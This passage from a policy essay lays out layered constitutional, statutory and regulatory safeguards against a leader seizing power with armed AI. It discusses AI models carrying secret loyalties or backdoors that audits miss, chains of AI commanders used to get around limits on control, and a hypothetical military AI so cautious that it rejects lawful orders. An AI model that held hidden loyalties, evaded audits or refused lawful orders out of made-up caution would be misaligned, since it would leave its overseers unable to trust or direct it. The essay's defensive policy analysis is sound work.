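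| Layer | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle, in the constitution | The rule against private command; a duty on AI systems to refuse clearly unlawful orders, whoever gives them; the change rules for every layer | Three fifths of all members of both houses, twice, with an election in between |
| Duties, in a statute | At least two independent suppliers; audits for secret loyalties; tamper-proof logs open to the legislature's inspectors; a second official's approval for large deployments | A majority of all members of both houses, in a bill on that subject alone; an old duty ends only when a replacement at least as protective takes effect |
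| Technical tests, in regulations | What counts as an armed AI system; how many of them one person may direct without a second approval; how auditors test for loyalty | An inspectorate can tighten them alone; loosening needs the legislature's approval, with a guaranteed vote within 60 days |
| Emergency exceptions | Suspension of a named duty, never of the principle | The president, in writing, for 30 days; both houses must vote for any renewal |

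The constitution also has to contain the rules for changing the lower layers. Otherwise a majority could first abolish the requirement for an equally protective replacement and then repeal the duties, much as 61 members of Israel's Knesset could remove the 80-vote protection for Jerusalem.

The limit on how many systems one person may direct shows why the rules are layered. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, which usually have several hundred soldiers each. Suppose the inspectorate lets one person direct 300 armed robots without a second approval, when each robot does roughly the work of one soldier. Three years later a new model does the work of four, so 300 robots can do the work of 1,200 soldiers. To hold one person to the same amount of force as before, the inspectorate has to cut the limit to 75, which it can do alone and quickly. If the number were in the constitution,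 the cut would take two votes and an election.

In the United States, the top layer would need a constitutional amendment, and Richard Albert argues that no amendment can now pass. Congress could enact the other three layers, but a later Congress could repeal them by ordinary statute.

### A hostile majority

Suppose the president's party wins 55 per cent of the seats in both houses. It cannot change the principle, and the courts can reject a weak replacement for a duty. The easiest way for it to weaken the law would be to leave every rule in place and cut the inspectorate's budget, perhaps by two thirds, as the Pentagon proposed for its testing office. To guard against this, the constitution could give the inspectorate the previous year's budget, adjusted for inflation, unless three fifths of members vote to reduce it.

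In a cleverer attack, the majority could exploit the word "lawful" by passing a statute that gives the president personal control of all police AI. The president's command would then be lawful and no longer private, so the principle would seem to allow it. The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" has the same weakness, because what it permits changes with the law. The principle therefore also needs to say that no law may give one person sole control of enough armed AI to seize power. This rule is harder to write for a country whose president is commander-in-chief. There, the president could still give the orders, but officials whom the president cannot dismiss would have to approve large deployments.

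The design may fail outright if one party holds 60 per cent of the seats. Hungary's Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2010 and again in 2014, so requiring an election between two votes would not have stopped it. A party that strong can also write a new constitution.

### A captured regulator

Suppose the president fills the inspectorate with allies. They cannot loosen the tests, but they can abuse their power to tighten them. For example, they could require a certificate that only the president's favoured supplier holds, which would drive out its competitors in the name of safety. The duty to use at least two suppliers prevents this if a court can suspend any test that leaves only one.

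Captured inspectors can also fail to do their job. They may never cut the limit of 300 robots, or they may approve a model that they know is loyal to the president. A deadline can deal with the first problem if missing it passes the review to the legislature's own auditor. The second problem is much harder because outsiders cannot tell a dishonest audit from an honest one that found nothing, particularly if they are not allowed to see the model. The law could let the opposition parties choose a second auditor with equal access, but if that auditor has much weaker AI than the developer, both audits may miss a secret loyalty.

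Gillibrand's bill has a related gap. It would require contractors to tell the Pentagon about tampering with training data within 72 hours, and about a newly discovered backdoor (a hidden way to control or misuse a model) within seven days. This would help if a foreign spy were responsible, but if the company's chief executive had ordered the tampering, the Pentagon would be relying on that executive's own company to report it.

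### A technical change that empties a definition

Gillibrand's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Suppose a new system chooses 500 targets and an officer approves them all with one keystroke. The officer has intervened, so a lawyer could argue that the definition doesn't cover the system, even though the system chose every target.

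The illustrative design puts the definition in the layer of technical tests, so the inspectorate can widen it as soon as anyone notices a gap. Until then the principle still applies, since it covers any AI that the armed forces or police use. A soldier or an opposition legislator would need a right to take the question to court, because ordinary citizens would struggle to show a personal injury.

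The same layer has to cover AI that commands other AI. Otherwise, a president limited to 300 robots could direct ten AI commanders with 300 robots each and claim to control only ten systems. Counting every machine that acts on the president's orders, directly or through other systems, prevents this.

Change outside the armed forces is harder to address. The principle does not cover a private security company with its own robots, or a developer whose models could hack the army's machines. Extending it to everyone would turn a rule about public force into a general law on AI, which legislators would have to amend much more often. Ordinary statutes would have to cover such companies instead, and a president allied with one developer could get them repealed.

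### A rule that proves harmful

Suppose the duty to get a second approval delays a battery of defensive missiles and people die in an attack. The president can suspend the duty for 30 days, which gives the legislature time to start writing an exemption. Drafters can foresee this problem, and both Gillibrand and Schiff exempt some defences against incoming missiles. Under this design, the exemption would have to protect against a power grab as well as the old duty did. Interceptors that cannot hit ground targets would probably qualify, but a system that could also fire on a crowd would not.

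A president could abuse the exception by staging or exaggerating an emergency and using the 30 days to move robots into the capital. Some coups are over in a day, so even a short suspension may be long enough. The law could shorten the period or forbid suspending the second-approval duty, but that could lead to deaths in a real emergency. Letting the president suspend the duty only for weapons outside the country seems the best compromise, though the capital's own air defences would still have to wait for approval.

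The most damaging mistake would be in the principle itself. Suppose the duty to refuse unlawful orders makes military AI too cautious, and during an invasion it rejects lawful orders to fire because it cannot settle a disputed point of law. The inspectorate can improve the tests that decide when an order is "clearly" unlawful, and that may be enough. If the fault is in the duty itself, no legislature can remove it until after the next election. The armed forces would then have to fight without those systems or break the constitution to use them. Breaking it, even for a good reason, would show someone later plotting a power grab how to do the same.
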